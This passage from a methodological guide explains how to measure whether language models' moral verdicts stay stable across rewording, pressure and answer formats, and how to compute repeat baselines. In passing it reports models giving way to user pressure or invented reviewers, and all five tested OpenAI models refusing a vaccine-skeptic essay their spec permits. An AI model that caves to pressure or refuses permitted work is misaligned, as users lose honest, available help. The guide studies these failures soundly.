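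Who the raters are matters as much as how many there are. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) notes that people's beliefs and identities can shape what they consider offensive, and the same is presumably true of what they consider blameworthy. People in one country might agree on whether an adult son owes his parents part of his salary, while people in another are divided. Twenty students from one university could all agree and mislead an evaluator whose model serves both countries. Raters should come from the population that will use the model, and evaluators should report where the raters came from when they publish the results.

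Any cut-off between settled and contested is partly arbitrary. The kidney study discussed in the section on baselines used agreement levels of 75% and 90%, which correspond to the rules for 20 raters in the table. Leaving a band between the groups is sensible because a scenario with 83% agreement does not clearly belong to either. If the evaluator publishes the vote counts, readers who prefer other cut-offs can regroup the scenarios.

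When there are more than two possible verdicts, the evaluator should apply the cut-off to the distinction the test reports, such as whether the narrator is to blame.

### Labels from authors and experts

Authors can label scenarios at almost no cost before any model runs. The "high ambiguity" label in MoralChoice is an example. When the norms belong to a profession, a few experienced practitioners may know better than 20 members of the public which questions their colleagues still argue about.

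The weakness of this approach is that it relies on one person's judgment. Someone trying to write hard cases may write ones that most readers find easy, and may miss a second reading of their own text. In Alam's study, a single annotator wrote the entire answer key. A later review picked out seven questions on which at least 11 of the 12 model configurations contradicted the key. Alam reread them and concluded that all seven allowed both answers. In one, the document gave prices from two share issues and the question didn't specify which issue it meant.

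Two people who label the scenarios independently, without seeing any model's answers, will catch some of these problems. Having raters check a sample, as Moore and colleagues did, is also worthwhile.

### Conflicts between written principles

Many developers train their models on a document that sets out how the model should behave. If two of its rules require different answers to the same request, an evaluator has a specific reason to call the case contested. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, searched for such cases. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three language models write requests in which each pair conflicts. In one request, a user who is about to face the board wants a paragraph saying that a move to the cloud will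 definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats.

The researchers rewrote many requests to favor one side or the other, then analysed over 300,000 scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to them. The researchers placed every response on a scale that Claude 4 Opus wrote for each request, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it). Their disagreement score is the standard deviation of the 12 placements, using whichever of the two values gives the larger result. They count a score of 1.5 or above as high disagreement, and any such score means that at least two models are three or more points apart.

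More than 70,000 scenarios showed wide divergence across most of the models. That is less than a quarter of the total, even though every request was written to force a trade-off. A conflict between principles is therefore weak evidence that models will disagree, and probably weak evidence that people will. For example, honesty and safety conflict when a violent man asks where his wife is hiding, but nearly everyone would lie to him.

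The researchers then tested whether disagreement pointed to faults in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. Three other judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) checked whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with it. By majority vote, all five models failed to comply clearly in 9.7% of high-disagreement scenarios, compared with 0.7% of low-disagreement ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that if the document were clear, at least one of five very different responses ought to satisfy it, so a scenario on which all five fail probably reveals a flaw in the text. They inspected the text and found some contradictions. For example, models are supposed to assume good intentions but also to withhold dangerous information, and a researcher's request can fall under both rules.

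How often this happens depends heavily on the judges. If a single judge's objection is enough to fail a response, the rate in high-disagreement scenarios rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. The judges' kappa was only 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the judges, o3, was also one of the five models tested.

Models can also agree when the rules are unclear. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the document tells them to present any point in a spectrum of opinion. An evaluator who looked only at how much the models differed would have missed this conflict.

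Evaluators should keep the text of the rules separate from the spread across models when grouping scenarios. They can label a scenario from the text alone by naming the two rules and the answer each requires. The spread across models is a form of panel agreement and has the same limitations.

### Agreement among a panel of models

A panel of models costs far less than a panel of people. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, is the best evidence so far that a panel of models finds unstable items. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, classified texts in 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a chatbot's reply was safe. The researchers then tried to change the verdicts, using methods that ranged from asking "Are you sure?" to a ten-turn argument with another model, and recorded the items on which verdicts changed.

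They compared three ways to predict the flips. Smaller majorities among the nine-model panel's first verdicts went with more flips, with a mean correlation of 0.59. The mean correlation was 0.42 for a verdict's stability under repetition at temperature zero and 0.37 for its stability when two opposing arguments swapped places. The panel's correlation had the same direction in all 84 combinations of task and type of pressure. Its average includes one dataset that the other two averages do not, and is 0.58 without that dataset.

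The comparison somewhat disadvantages repetition. At temperature zero, models changed their verdicts in only 0% to 9% of trials, depending on the task, so most items tied for perfect stability, which left little variation to predict from. Repetition at an ordinary temperature might predict better, but the researchers did not test that. They also measured instability under pressure, not under rewording.

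In an additional analysis, they used a safety dataset that recorded whether all three human annotators had agreed on an item or only two. When the models were shown invented reviewers who all took the opposite view, they flipped on 26.6% of the unanimous items and 37.0% of the split ones on a two-way scale, and on 40.1% and 50.8% on a five-point scale. These models, which are more recent than those in the studies described earlier, were less stable where people disagreed. The gap is modest, but labels from three raters will understate it, as the table of rating schemes shows. However, the annotators were applying a safety policy, so some of the splits may reflect unclear rules more than contested norms.

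Panels of models can also be unanimous where people are divided. All 12 configurations gave the same answer to four of Alam's seven ambiguous questions. Kim and Flanigan also found that broad agreement among models was a poor guide to whether people agreed. A split panel is therefore a useful sign that a scenario should get human ratings, but unanimity is not good evidence that the scenario is settled.

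### The tested model's own uncertainty

The method that takes the least effort is to run the tested model several times on each scenario and label as contested those on which its verdicts vary. Used carelessly, this method produces the result it is supposed to test. For example, a model might have a 10% chance of flipping its verdict in each comparison, with ten comparisons on each of 1,000 scenarios. By luck, some scenarios will show three or four flips and others none. An evaluator who labels the 150 scenarios with the most flips as contested, then calculates flip rates from the same comparisons, will report a rate of about 26% for them and 7% for the rest, although the model is equally stable on all of them.

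The remedy is to use separate runs for grouping and for measuring:

1. Run the original prompt of each scenario ten times and assign the scenario to a group according to how much the verdicts vary.
2. Put those ten runs aside and do not use them again.
3. Run the original prompt afresh to get the reference verdict and the repeat baseline, then run the variations and count the flips.

In the example, both groups would now flip about 10% of the time, because the chance variation that determined each scenario's group doesn't carry over to the new runs. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took a similar precaution when they analyzed spread.

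Separate runs remove the effect of luck but not the circularity. If a model's answers to a scenario really are unstable, they will vary in the second set of runs too, so a high flip rate there only confirms how the evaluator chose the group. Subtracting the repeat baseline helps, but the group still consists of scenarios that are hard for this model, whether or not people disagree about them. "Uncertain for this model" is therefore a more accurate label than "contested", and because the group will differ from one model to the next, its flip rates can't be compared across models.

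Panels share the problem to a lesser degree. In *Jagged Judges*, the majority was formed from the first verdicts of nine models and then used to predict flips by the same nine models, counted from those first verdicts. A first verdict that was unusual for its model would shrink the majority and would probably flip back later. This effect was probably small, because most models seldom changed their verdicts on repetition, but an evaluator can avoid it by leaving the tested model off the panel. The same applies to the disagreement score of Zhang and colleagues. One model among 12 has limited influence on the score, but the researchers also computed it for pairs, such as GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, where each model contributes half.

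### Norms, missing facts, vague wording and rater error

Whatever the method, a scenario is contested only if raters disagree about norms, and a split in their judgments can have other causes. Suppose a woman refuses to lend her brother money after telling him she would "be there for him", and raters disagree about whether she did wrong. The scenario is contested if they differ over what siblings owe each other. But they might instead be making different guesses about whether he repaid his last loan, or reading her promise in different ways. Some might also have confused who asked whom.

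| Why the raters split | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Different norms | They cite different obligations and give the same verdict when asked again | Keep the scenario and label it contested |
| Missing fact | They name something they would need to know, or assume different things | Add the fact and collect new ratings |
| Vague wording | They retell the events differently | Rewrite the passage and collect new ratings |
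| Rater error | They change their verdicts when asked again, or fail a question about the story | Replace careless raters and add more |

Agreement statistics alone cannot separate these causes. *The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not*, Ryan SangBaek Kim's account of a 2026 study published on a Springer Nature site, describes how three trained raters assessed 1,500 model responses to moral conflicts. They judged whether a response had "collapsed", meaning it had stopped keeping both sides of the conflict in view and retreated, for instance, into generic reassurance. They did not judge who was right. Pairs of raters agreed about 57% of the time, but their kappa was 0.04 to 0.05, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement. Kim treats the disagreement as neither mere noise nor proof of differing values, and lists ambiguity, different thresholds and ordinary error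 among the possible causes.

That caution is justified, because careful raters would also produce a kappa near zero if people were evenly divided on every item. Asking the same raters again after a week or two is more informative. If 12 raters split 7–5 and nearly all repeat their verdicts, the split reflects stable differences between them, and their comments can show whether they differ over norms or assumed facts. If many change their verdicts, the split is better evidence that the raters are inconsistent than that the scenario is contested. Collecting more ratings also helps, because accidental errors average out while real divisions remain. *What Majority Labels Hide* cites research in which disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another persisted as ratings accumulated.

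Missing facts seem to make models unstable too. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which prompts that left out necessary information were twice as likely to get worse results after a change of model or prompt. Alam's benchmark, Probity, shows models an extract from a longer filing, and for 17 of its 470 questions, the extract did not contain the evidence for the answer. On those questions, models' answers varied across 20 runs in 33.8% of cases, compared with 8.7% on questions that passed the audit.

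Alam tested whether the missing evidence caused the instability. The ten questions that could be repaired were each given a new extract of the same length that included the evidence. Alam had predicted in writing before the test that the rate of unstable answers would fall below 16.1%. It fell from 26.7% to 20.8%, with an interval that included no change, and Alam withdrew the causal claim. Ten questions are too few to show that repairs never work, and the affected questions were also harder and mostly numerical. But adding a missing fact may not fix a scenario, so the evaluator should then collect new ratings and measure the model again.

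*Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) reached a related conclusion about models that answer questions on medical images. The researchers had hoped to detect when a model was not relying on the image by checking whether its answer changed under vague expressions of doubt. In the full data, answers changed at least as much with the image as without it, and the researchers concluded that instability reflected how far the question left its answer open. An evaluator who uses unstable answers to find contested scenarios can therefore find underdescribed ones just as easily.

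### A default and a cheaper fallback

For most evaluations, the best default is to collect at least 20 human ratings per scenario from people who resemble the model's users. Before the ratings are collected, two colleagues should check every scenario for missing facts and double meanings. The rating form should include a question about the events, provide space for raters to note anything else they would need to know, and repeat a few scenarios. Scenarios with at least 90% agreement go into the settled group and those with 75% or less go into the contested group, unless the comments point to a missing fact or vague wording. The evaluator reports scenarios between 75% and 90% separately.

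At 20 ratings each, 200 scenarios require 4,000 ratings. If only 15% of the available scenarios are contested, a random 200 will contain about 30 contested ones, which is a small sample for estimating a flip rate. The evaluator can find more by choosing 100 scenarios at random and another 100 on which a panel of other models disagrees. The evaluator still uses the human ratings to assign each scenario to a group. Because this selection raises the share of contested scenarios, any average over the whole test must weight each group by its share of the original pool.

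With a small budget, it is better to have 20 raters judge 50 scenarios than to have three judge 333, which costs about the same. Two authors first label the full set independently, and a scenario is marked contested only if both consider it contested. If a panel splits on a scenario, they look at it again. The raters then judge 25 scenarios drawn at random from each label, and the evaluator publishes how many labels they confirmed. Groups that rest mainly on the authors' judgment should be called "presumed settled" and "presumed contested" in every table. If there is no money for raters, the evaluator can use the authors' labels alone under those names, but should use the tested model's own uncertainty only in a separate analysis with separate runs.

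## Choosing what to vary and how the model may answer

After grouping the scenarios, the evaluator has to decide what to change about them. Each change assumes that the right verdict should stay the same, and that assumption is much easier to defend for some changes than for others. We start with the easiest to defend.

### From exact repeats to arguments

Sending the same prompt twice keeps the content fixed, so a flip in the model's answer means only that its answers are partly random or that the provider changed something between the two runs.

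Reordering the answer options, or swapping their letters, is almost as safe. If the answer flips, the model responded to a position or a letter. This reading is open to objection only if the order carries meaning, as in a scale from "definitely wrong" to "definitely right". *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models act on their own moral judgments, describes the options without evaluative words, labels them with neutral letters and reshuffles them on every run. Reshuffling prevents a preference for one position from favoring any verdict, but it also turns that preference into random variation, so a model that always picks the first option will look unstable under exact repetition. To measure the effect of order, evaluators should run each order equally often and record the results for each separately.

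A changed verdict is weaker evidence of fragility when the edit alters the story, because the altered details may matter. One of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's surface edits removed the sentence giving the narrator's age, height and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdicts. A reader could easily think those details mattered. Another edit added that a conversation about an inheritance took place over breakfast, and at least three models again changed their verdicts. Of the two results, only the second is good evidence of fragility, because it is much harder to argue that the breakfast matters.

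Changing the narrator's point of view changes more than the wording. A sensible reader may discount a first-person account because its narrator has an interest in the verdict, but has no such reason to discount a neutral third-person account. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that their retellings can subtly change how much agency the text implies and how prominent people's intentions are. In the gaming-chair post, the published excerpt also changes "my ex" to "their partner". If the verdict flips, it depends on who tells the story. That matters to users, but a judge who allows for self-interest could defend the flip.

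Moving the instructions to the system message leaves the story unchanged, so where this change belongs in the order is debatable. It comes after point of view because a developer could argue that a model assigned a formal role in the system message should judge more strictly than one chatting with a user. If the instructions are the same in both places, a flip means that the verdict depends on how someone built the application. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe their instructions as identical, but the prompts in their appendices differ. The system-message version shortens the definitions of the verdicts and, for "no one at fault", omits the remark that nobody needs to be held accountable. Some of the flips that the study attributes to placement may therefore come from the wording.

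A model that flips its verdict when a narrator reports what her friends think may be deferring to them. But friends who know both parties have information that the model lacks, and anyone who treats other people's moral judgments as evidence could defend the new verdict. Some persuasion cues in the Reddit study give facts rather than opinions, such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", which reports past conduct that a good judge would take into account. One self-justification cue replaced "I felt bad for blowing up", which removed a sign of remorse. A flip rate should exclude flips after changes like these.

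A cleaner test attributes the opinion to someone who knows no more than the model, such as a stranger who has read the same post. The evaluator should run it in both directions, as Kim and Flanigan did with their notes. Inserting a mundane sentence of similar length in the same place shows whether any addition would have the same effect. *Principled Under Pressure* uses this kind of control, replacing sentences about a bonus and a job with ordinary ones.

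Sustained pressure from a user is the variation least likely to leave the content unchanged, because people who keep arguing usually bring in new reasons. If the model changes its verdict after bare disagreement, that suggests it gives way to pressure, but a change after a good argument may be what the user needs. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) recommends getting an independent verdict before the disagreement starts, since otherwise it is hard to tell whether the model yielded, was uncertain, or responded to the framing. The evaluator also needs a control conversation in which the user neutrally asks for the verdict again, because a second turn may change the answer even without pressure.

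### 48,000 simulated conversations

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested several of these variations on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are newer than the models in most of the work described so far. The study used 200 dilemmas, half everyday problems and half choices that an AI agent might face. In each, a scripted user asked whether to take an action and gave one reason for it and one against.

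The researchers presented the two reasons in either order, in one message or two. The user said "I think I should", "I think I should not" or neither. The researchers then added nothing, an irrelevant remark about the weather or a relevant new fact, writing the remark and the fact either normally or in capital letters. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 60 versions of each dilemma, or 48,000 conversations across four models.

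The models answered in free text, and a judge model placed each reply on a scale from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). In a sample of 50 questions per model, the judge's scores exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time, while two humans matched each other 94% of the time.

When the user stated a view, the final advice from GPT and the two Gemini models moved towards it by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points on a scale two points long. The study reports this as a shift of "up to 6.5%", which is a percentage of the scale's length, not the share of answers that flipped. Individual cases moved by as much as 1.5 points. Claude's average shift was not statistically significant.

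When users stated a view, the conversation also included an extra exchange, in which the model's scripted first reply asked what the user thought. Comparing these conversations with ones that had no stated view therefore mixes the effects of the opinion and the extra exchange. Comparing "I think I should" with "I think I should not" would isolate the effect of the opinion.

Structure had a larger effect than opinion. Swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the recommendation for or against the action in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Putting the same reasons in two messages instead of one reversed it in 10% to 24%. On average, the advice leaned towards the reason the user raised last, but this was significant only when the reasons came in separate messages. Part of this lean may be defensible, because a user who raises an objection after hearing the advice could be signalling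 that it matters more. The study also has no repeat baseline, because each conversation ran only once. The runs were at temperature zero, but the researchers note that hosted models are not fully deterministic even then.

The new facts tested whether the models changed their advice when they should. For example, after a model advised exposing a resort's unethical practices, the user might reply that there was no WiFi and only two hours left before departure. In the everyday dilemmas, all four models shifted their advice in the direction the new fact supported, by up to 0.66 points, and none shifted after the remark about the weather. In the AI-agent dilemmas, Claude shifted by only about 0.15 points when the new fact favored the action. Such a small shift could reflect caution about risky actions or rigidity, but a test that measured only stability would count it as a success. Because the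 researchers chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, their results don't show whether the models' advice is any steadier in settled scenarios.

### Checking that the content is unchanged

A rewriting model may change the moral content even when it is instructed to preserve it. In the Reddit study, two reviewers audited 100 of the rewritten posts, and both judged that all 100 preserved the core conflict. When they looked for unintended changes, however, one flagged 19 posts and the other flagged 8. They agreed on 75 posts, which implies that they flagged only one post in common and 26 between them. Some of these changes were probably trivial, such as a shift in tone. But asking only whether a rewrite preserves the core conflict is evidently too coarse a check, and one reviewer working alone will miss much of what another would notice.

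It is more useful to show reviewers both versions side by side, without saying which is the original, and ask them to list every difference that could affect someone's verdict. They must not know whether the model's verdict flipped, or they will search the flipped pairs harder for differences that would justify the flip, and rejecting those pairs will artificially lower the flip rate.

Evaluators can also have separate groups of people judge the two versions and then compare their verdicts. This tests equivalence more directly, but to have an 80% chance of detecting that the share of "at fault" verdicts rises from 50% to 70%, an evaluator needs about 93 raters for each version of a single scenario. The method is therefore better for checking a few important variations than for screening all of them.

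Contested scenarios need the stricter check because a small detail can rightly tip a balanced case. Suppose a detail moves people from a 50–50 split to 60–40. On the logistic scale, which statisticians commonly use for such shifts, a detail of equal strength would move a 95–5 split only to about 93–7. Undetected changes in content will therefore cause more flips in contested scenarios than in settled ones, which is the pattern the evaluator is testing for.

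A reasonable rule is to reject a variation if any of three reviewers can name a difference and explain how it might change the verdict. The evaluator should apply the same rule to settled scenarios, so that different filters do not create a gap between the groups. The evaluator should also publish the number of rejected variations by type and by group, and the flip rate with and without them. If excluding the rejected variations removes most of the contested group's excess flip rate, the model was probably responding to content.

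### What forced choice does to an undecided model

Suppose a test accepts only "at fault" or "not at fault", but the model would answer that either verdict is defensible if the test allowed it. If the model picks at random, its verdict will flip in half of all comparisons. If it always picks the first option, its verdict will never flip when the question is reworded and will always flip when the options are swapped. The same underlying view can therefore produce a flip rate of 0%, 50% or 100%.

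*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this loss of information for people and models that rate chatbot output. It distinguishes a forced choice, in which the rater picks one answer, from a response set, in which the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable. A rater may find only "yes" reasonable, only "no", or both, so a forced choice between "yes" and "no" has to represent three positions with two options. The researchers prove that nobody can recover those positions from forced choices alone, even when raters make no errors. Adding a "maybe" option solves the problem if the instructions tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

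*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the available answers can matter. The researchers asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness or privacy, took priority, and had them choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where such values conflict. Each exercise produced a ranking of 16 values. The researchers compared the two rankings under a forced choice, then let the models also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

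On the direct questions about values, models chose the added options in 48.2% to 100% of cases. Mahajan and colleagues left those answers out of the rankings. When they offered the options only for the direct questions, the two rankings agreed much more closely, and the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When they offered the options in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because few decisive answers remained.

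The study shows that the same models can look coherent or incoherent depending on where the evaluator offers neutral answers. The forced choices in the dilemmas still contained some information, because they matched the preferences the models had volunteered elsewhere. A model may also answer "depends" to avoid choosing, even when it leans one way.

### Separating a verdict from the word "yes"

A model with a view can seem to change it because of how the options are presented. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, studied models that say "yes" both when asked whether they approve of an action and when asked whether they oppose it, or "no" to both. The data come from 1.35 million trials using 20 familiar moral dilemmas on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations.

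The table illustrates Huang's method with a hypothetical model. It shows how often the model endorses an action, by answering either "yes" to "Do you approve?" or "no" to "Do you oppose?".

| Printed order | "Do you approve?" | "Do you oppose?" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" first | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| "No" first | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

An evaluator who always printed "yes" first would find a bias of 40 points but could not tell how much came from the word and how much from its position. If the evaluator tests both orders, the average of the two differences gives the effect of the word "yes" (20 points), and half the gap between those differences gives the effect of being printed first (also 20 points). The average of all four cells, 60%, estimates the model's stance with both effects removed.

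A tendency to answer "yes" is still ambiguous, because the model may favour the word itself or may favour affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang therefore replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, varying which label stood for which answer and where it appeared. Huang calls any remaining tendency to affirm the proposal "verdict attachment".

The models differed in the kind of effect they showed as well as its size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking had the largest apparent bias, −91 points, of which −70 came from the word and −21 from the position. It tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. An evaluator who reworded the stories but kept a single question format could have found this model very consistent. GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning turned off had an apparent bias of only −8 points, with an interval that included zero, but a verdict attachment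 of 42 points. A pull towards the word "no" may have hidden the attachment in the yes–no test, or the neutral labels may have brought it out.

More reasoning reduced some of these effects but did not remove the problem. As Luna's reasoning effort increased, its verdict attachment fell from 42 to 22 points, but its apparent bias stayed at about −8.

The bias was largest in dilemmas where a model's separate ratings on numerical scales indicated that it was nearly undecided, and the effects almost vanished where it had a clear view. Response format can therefore concentrate flips in dilemmas where the model is nearly undecided, even if the story never changes. Because the main analysis used only 18 dilemmas, the size of each effect is uncertain despite the huge number of trials.

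### Scoring neutral answers and free text

A move from support to neutrality is a smaller change than a reversal, like a move between neighbouring verdicts in the Reddit study. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked models for their stance on politicians' social media posts, using five multiple-choice prompts and two that asked for a written reply or comment. Agreement among the multiple-choice prompts was 60.8% for the base version of Gemma 3 12B and 49.5% for the version trained to follow instructions. The share of neutral answers was also different, at 3.1% for the base version and 22.1% for the trained one. With neutral and "not sure" answers removed, agreement was almost the same, at 67.8% and 68.2%.

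The researchers also examined 30 inconsistent cases by hand under each of the three ways of asking, making 90 assessments. A judge model had mislabeled the answer in three, and the stance was weak or qualified in 22. Nine answers cited missing context, five were refusals, and ten missed the post's main point. Osman and colleagues conclude that disagreement between prompts does not necessarily mean that the underlying stance is unstable. That conclusion is fair for refusals and judge errors but less clear for weak stances, because being close to neutral may well be what causes a model to give different answers. The researchers picked the cases to cover common patterns of disagreement, so the counts do not measure how often each cause occurs in general.

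For moral scenarios, a workable format offers "at fault", "not at fault", "either verdict is defensible" and "I need a specific missing fact", with refusals recorded separately. "Either verdict is defensible" differs from "no one was at fault", which is a verdict about the people involved. The options must also be mutually exclusive. In one of the Reddit study's prompts, "not in the wrong" covered only the poster, so a model that blamed nobody could correctly choose either that label or "no one". The following table shows how to count changes.

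| Change between two answers | How to count it |
|---|---|
| "At fault" and "not at fault" | A reversal |
| A verdict and "either is defensible" | A change of commitment |
| Any answer and "I need a missing fact" | A change of commitment, and a reason to recheck the scenario |
| Any answer and a refusal or unreadable reply | Outside the flip rate, with its frequency published |

Suppose that in 100 comparisons, 54 pairs keep the same verdict, 6 reverse it, 25 change between a verdict and "either is defensible", and 15 stay at "either". The flip rate is 31%, but only 6% of comparisons are reversals. Among the 60 pairs with a verdict on both sides, the reversal rate is 10%. The evaluator should publish the counts behind all three figures. Without them, readers can't tell whether a model improved its reversal rate only by giving fewer verdicts.

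Free text avoids the printed options, but a person or a classifier must then turn each reply into a verdict. Huang had models choose between two described courses of action in their own words. Two judge models then labeled each reply with one of the courses or "no clear commitment". The judges agreed on 99.3% of replies and never assigned opposite decisions, and both found a clear decision in 97.5% of replies. In the Reddit study's test without instructions, the classifier chose "no verdict" for 40% of the validation replies, while human raters did so for 15% to 19%. Free-text prompts should therefore ask explicitly for a decision and leave only its form open.

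Labeling errors also create flips. In a check, the judge used by Osman and colleagues labeled 28 of 35 comments (80%) correctly. If a judge makes errors at that rate independently on two replies with the same meaning, it will give them different labels at least 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The repeat baseline must therefore include the labeling step and use new replies from the tested model each time.

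Evaluators also need to choose the judge carefully. In a case study by Guerdan and colleagues, the judge that agreed most with people's forced choices made the same allow-or-block decision as people for 55% of comments, while another judge did so for 84%. This result assumes that 30% of raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If the share were 20% or less, selecting by agreement with forced choices would have picked the best judge. Since the dataset doesn't reveal the true share, evaluators should ask the people who validate a judge to mark every label they consider reasonable.

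### A minimal set of variations

For a test of everyday moral judgments, the variations below cover the main sources of change at moderate cost. The scenario, instructions and answer options stay the same except where noted.

| What to run | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt again | Gives the repeat baseline |
| The same options in reverse order | Shows whether position decides close cases, with almost no dispute about content |
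| One rewording that passed the reviewers' check | Provides the main flip rate for comparing settled and contested scenarios |
| A third-person retelling with the same answer labels | Tests dependence on the narrator without the change of labels that complicates the Reddit results |
| A stranger's opinion for and against the narrator, plus a mundane sentence as a control | Separates the pull of an opinion from the effect of adding text |
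| A new fact that should change the verdict | Identifies models that are stable because they ignore reasons, and stays out of the flip rate |
| A free-text decision on a random part of each group | Shows whether the printed options create or hide flips |

Instruction placement belongs in the set of variations only if the model will run in applications that place instructions differently. Sustained pressure needs a separate test with its own neutral conversations, and its flip rate should not be averaged with the others.

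## Baselines: how much change to expect when nothing has changed

The minimal set of variations begins with an exact repeat, which shows how many flips to expect when the wording stays the same. In closely balanced scenarios, this baseline can account for most of the flips seen when the wording changes.

### Deriving the repeat baseline

Suppose a model answers "at fault" in 70% of runs on one prompt and "not at fault" in the other 30%. Two independent runs both produce "at fault" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both produce "not at fault" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They agree 58% of the time and disagree 42% of the time. In general, if *p* stands for the probability of each verdict in turn,

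repeat baseline = 1 − Σ*p*².

| Verdict probabilities | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0% |
| 95/5 | 9.5% |
| 70/30 | 42% |
| 50/50 | 50% |

A balanced scenario therefore has a high baseline by construction, even if the model isn't evenly divided. A model that splits 70/30 has a clear preference, but its baseline is 42%, close to the 50% maximum for two verdicts. With four possible answers, the maximum rises to 75%, so baselines from tests with different numbers of options are not comparable.

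The probabilities in the formula are for a single scenario, so the evaluator should calculate the baseline for each scenario and then average the results, rather than apply the formula to a group's verdict totals. For example, a model that always blames the narrator in half the scenarios and never does in the other half has a repeat baseline of zero, even though its verdict totals are split 50/50.

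In practice, the evaluator observes runs rather than the underlying probabilities. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) compares every pair of runs on the same item and calculates the share that differ. Ten runs that split 7–3 make 45 pairs, of which 21 (7 × 3) differ, or 46.7%. Putting 0.7 and 0.3 into the formula would give 42%, which is too low on average because the formula counts each run as agreeing with itself. Two runs per scenario are enough for an unbiased average over a group of scenarios, but they give almost no information about any one scenario.

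Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's noise range of 4–13% is the share of scenarios on which the runs were not unanimous. This share is no substitute for the rate at which pairs of runs disagree, because it grows with the number of runs. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, three runs fail to be unanimous 14% of the time and ten runs 40% of the time, while the disagreement between pairs stays at 9.5%.

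The baseline also has to use the same kind of comparison as the measurement it corrects. If the evaluator compares the majority verdict from three runs of the original prompt with a single run of the reworded prompt, the baseline should compare a majority of three with a single fresh run of the original. When the model's verdicts split 70/30, that baseline is 39%. Subtracting the 42% expected between two single runs would therefore understate the real change by about 3 points.

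### A separate baseline for each group

Model A, the invented model from earlier, flips in 3% of comparisons on its 850 settled scenarios and in 45% on its 150 contested ones. Suppose exact repeats differ in 2% of settled cases and 38% of contested cases. Over the whole test, the repeat baseline is then 0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 38% = 7.4%.

| | Settled | Contested | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate after rewording | 3% | 45% | 9.3% |
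| Repeat baseline | 2% | 38% | 7.4% |
| Flip rate minus the pooled baseline | −4.4 points | 37.6 points | 1.9 points |
| Flip rate minus the group's own baseline | 1 point | 7 points | 1.9 points |

When each group is compared with its own baseline, the excess flip rate is 7 points for contested cases and 1 point for settled ones. Subtracting the pooled baseline from each group instead would wrongly suggest that rewording adds about 38 points of instability in contested cases and makes settled verdicts steadier than leaving the prompt unchanged. The pooled baseline is appropriate only for the average over the whole test.

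When someone rephrases a contested question, Model A gives a different verdict 45% of the time. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change how often users see this, but the baseline should affect how a developer responds. Making Model A insensitive to wording would lower the rate only to about 38%, because most of those flips would happen even if the question were repeated word for word.

Real baselines can be just as uneven. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests in which a judge model decides which of two responses is better. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge the same pairs of responses to 500 requests three times, using the same instructions and model version at temperature zero. The overall scores were 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100. On average, however, two runs gave different outcomes (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of requests. Between the first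 two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favor of one model and 49 in favor of the other, so the changes almost cancelled out in the overall score.

Yorke measured how close each decision was in one run and counted changes between the other runs. Outcomes changed on 43.4% of requests where the judge had rated the responses as tied and on about 5% of those where it had a clear preference. An evaluator who subtracted 21.2% everywhere would have made the same mistake as with Model A.

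The 21.2% figure is not typical of judge models. Yorke chose two models whose published win rate against each other was near 50%, which makes close calls more common. Each outcome also combined two calls to the judge, one for each order of the responses, and most changes were into or out of a tie. Only 2.0% of outcomes switched from one winner to the other. Ayyagari ran four other judges ten times each, also at temperature zero, and found that pairs of runs disagreed between 0.13% and 9.7% of the time, depending on the judge and benchmark.

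Ayyagari also reports that the main judge's answers differed in about 40% of pairs of runs, counting only items where its answer ever changed. This is weaker evidence that the changes are concentrated in certain items than it looks, because leaving out the items that never changed guarantees a high average. If one run out of ten differs from the rest, the item has a rate of 20%, and if the runs split 5–5, the rate is 56%. Yorke avoided this problem by measuring closeness in a separate run.

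### Where subtraction goes wrong

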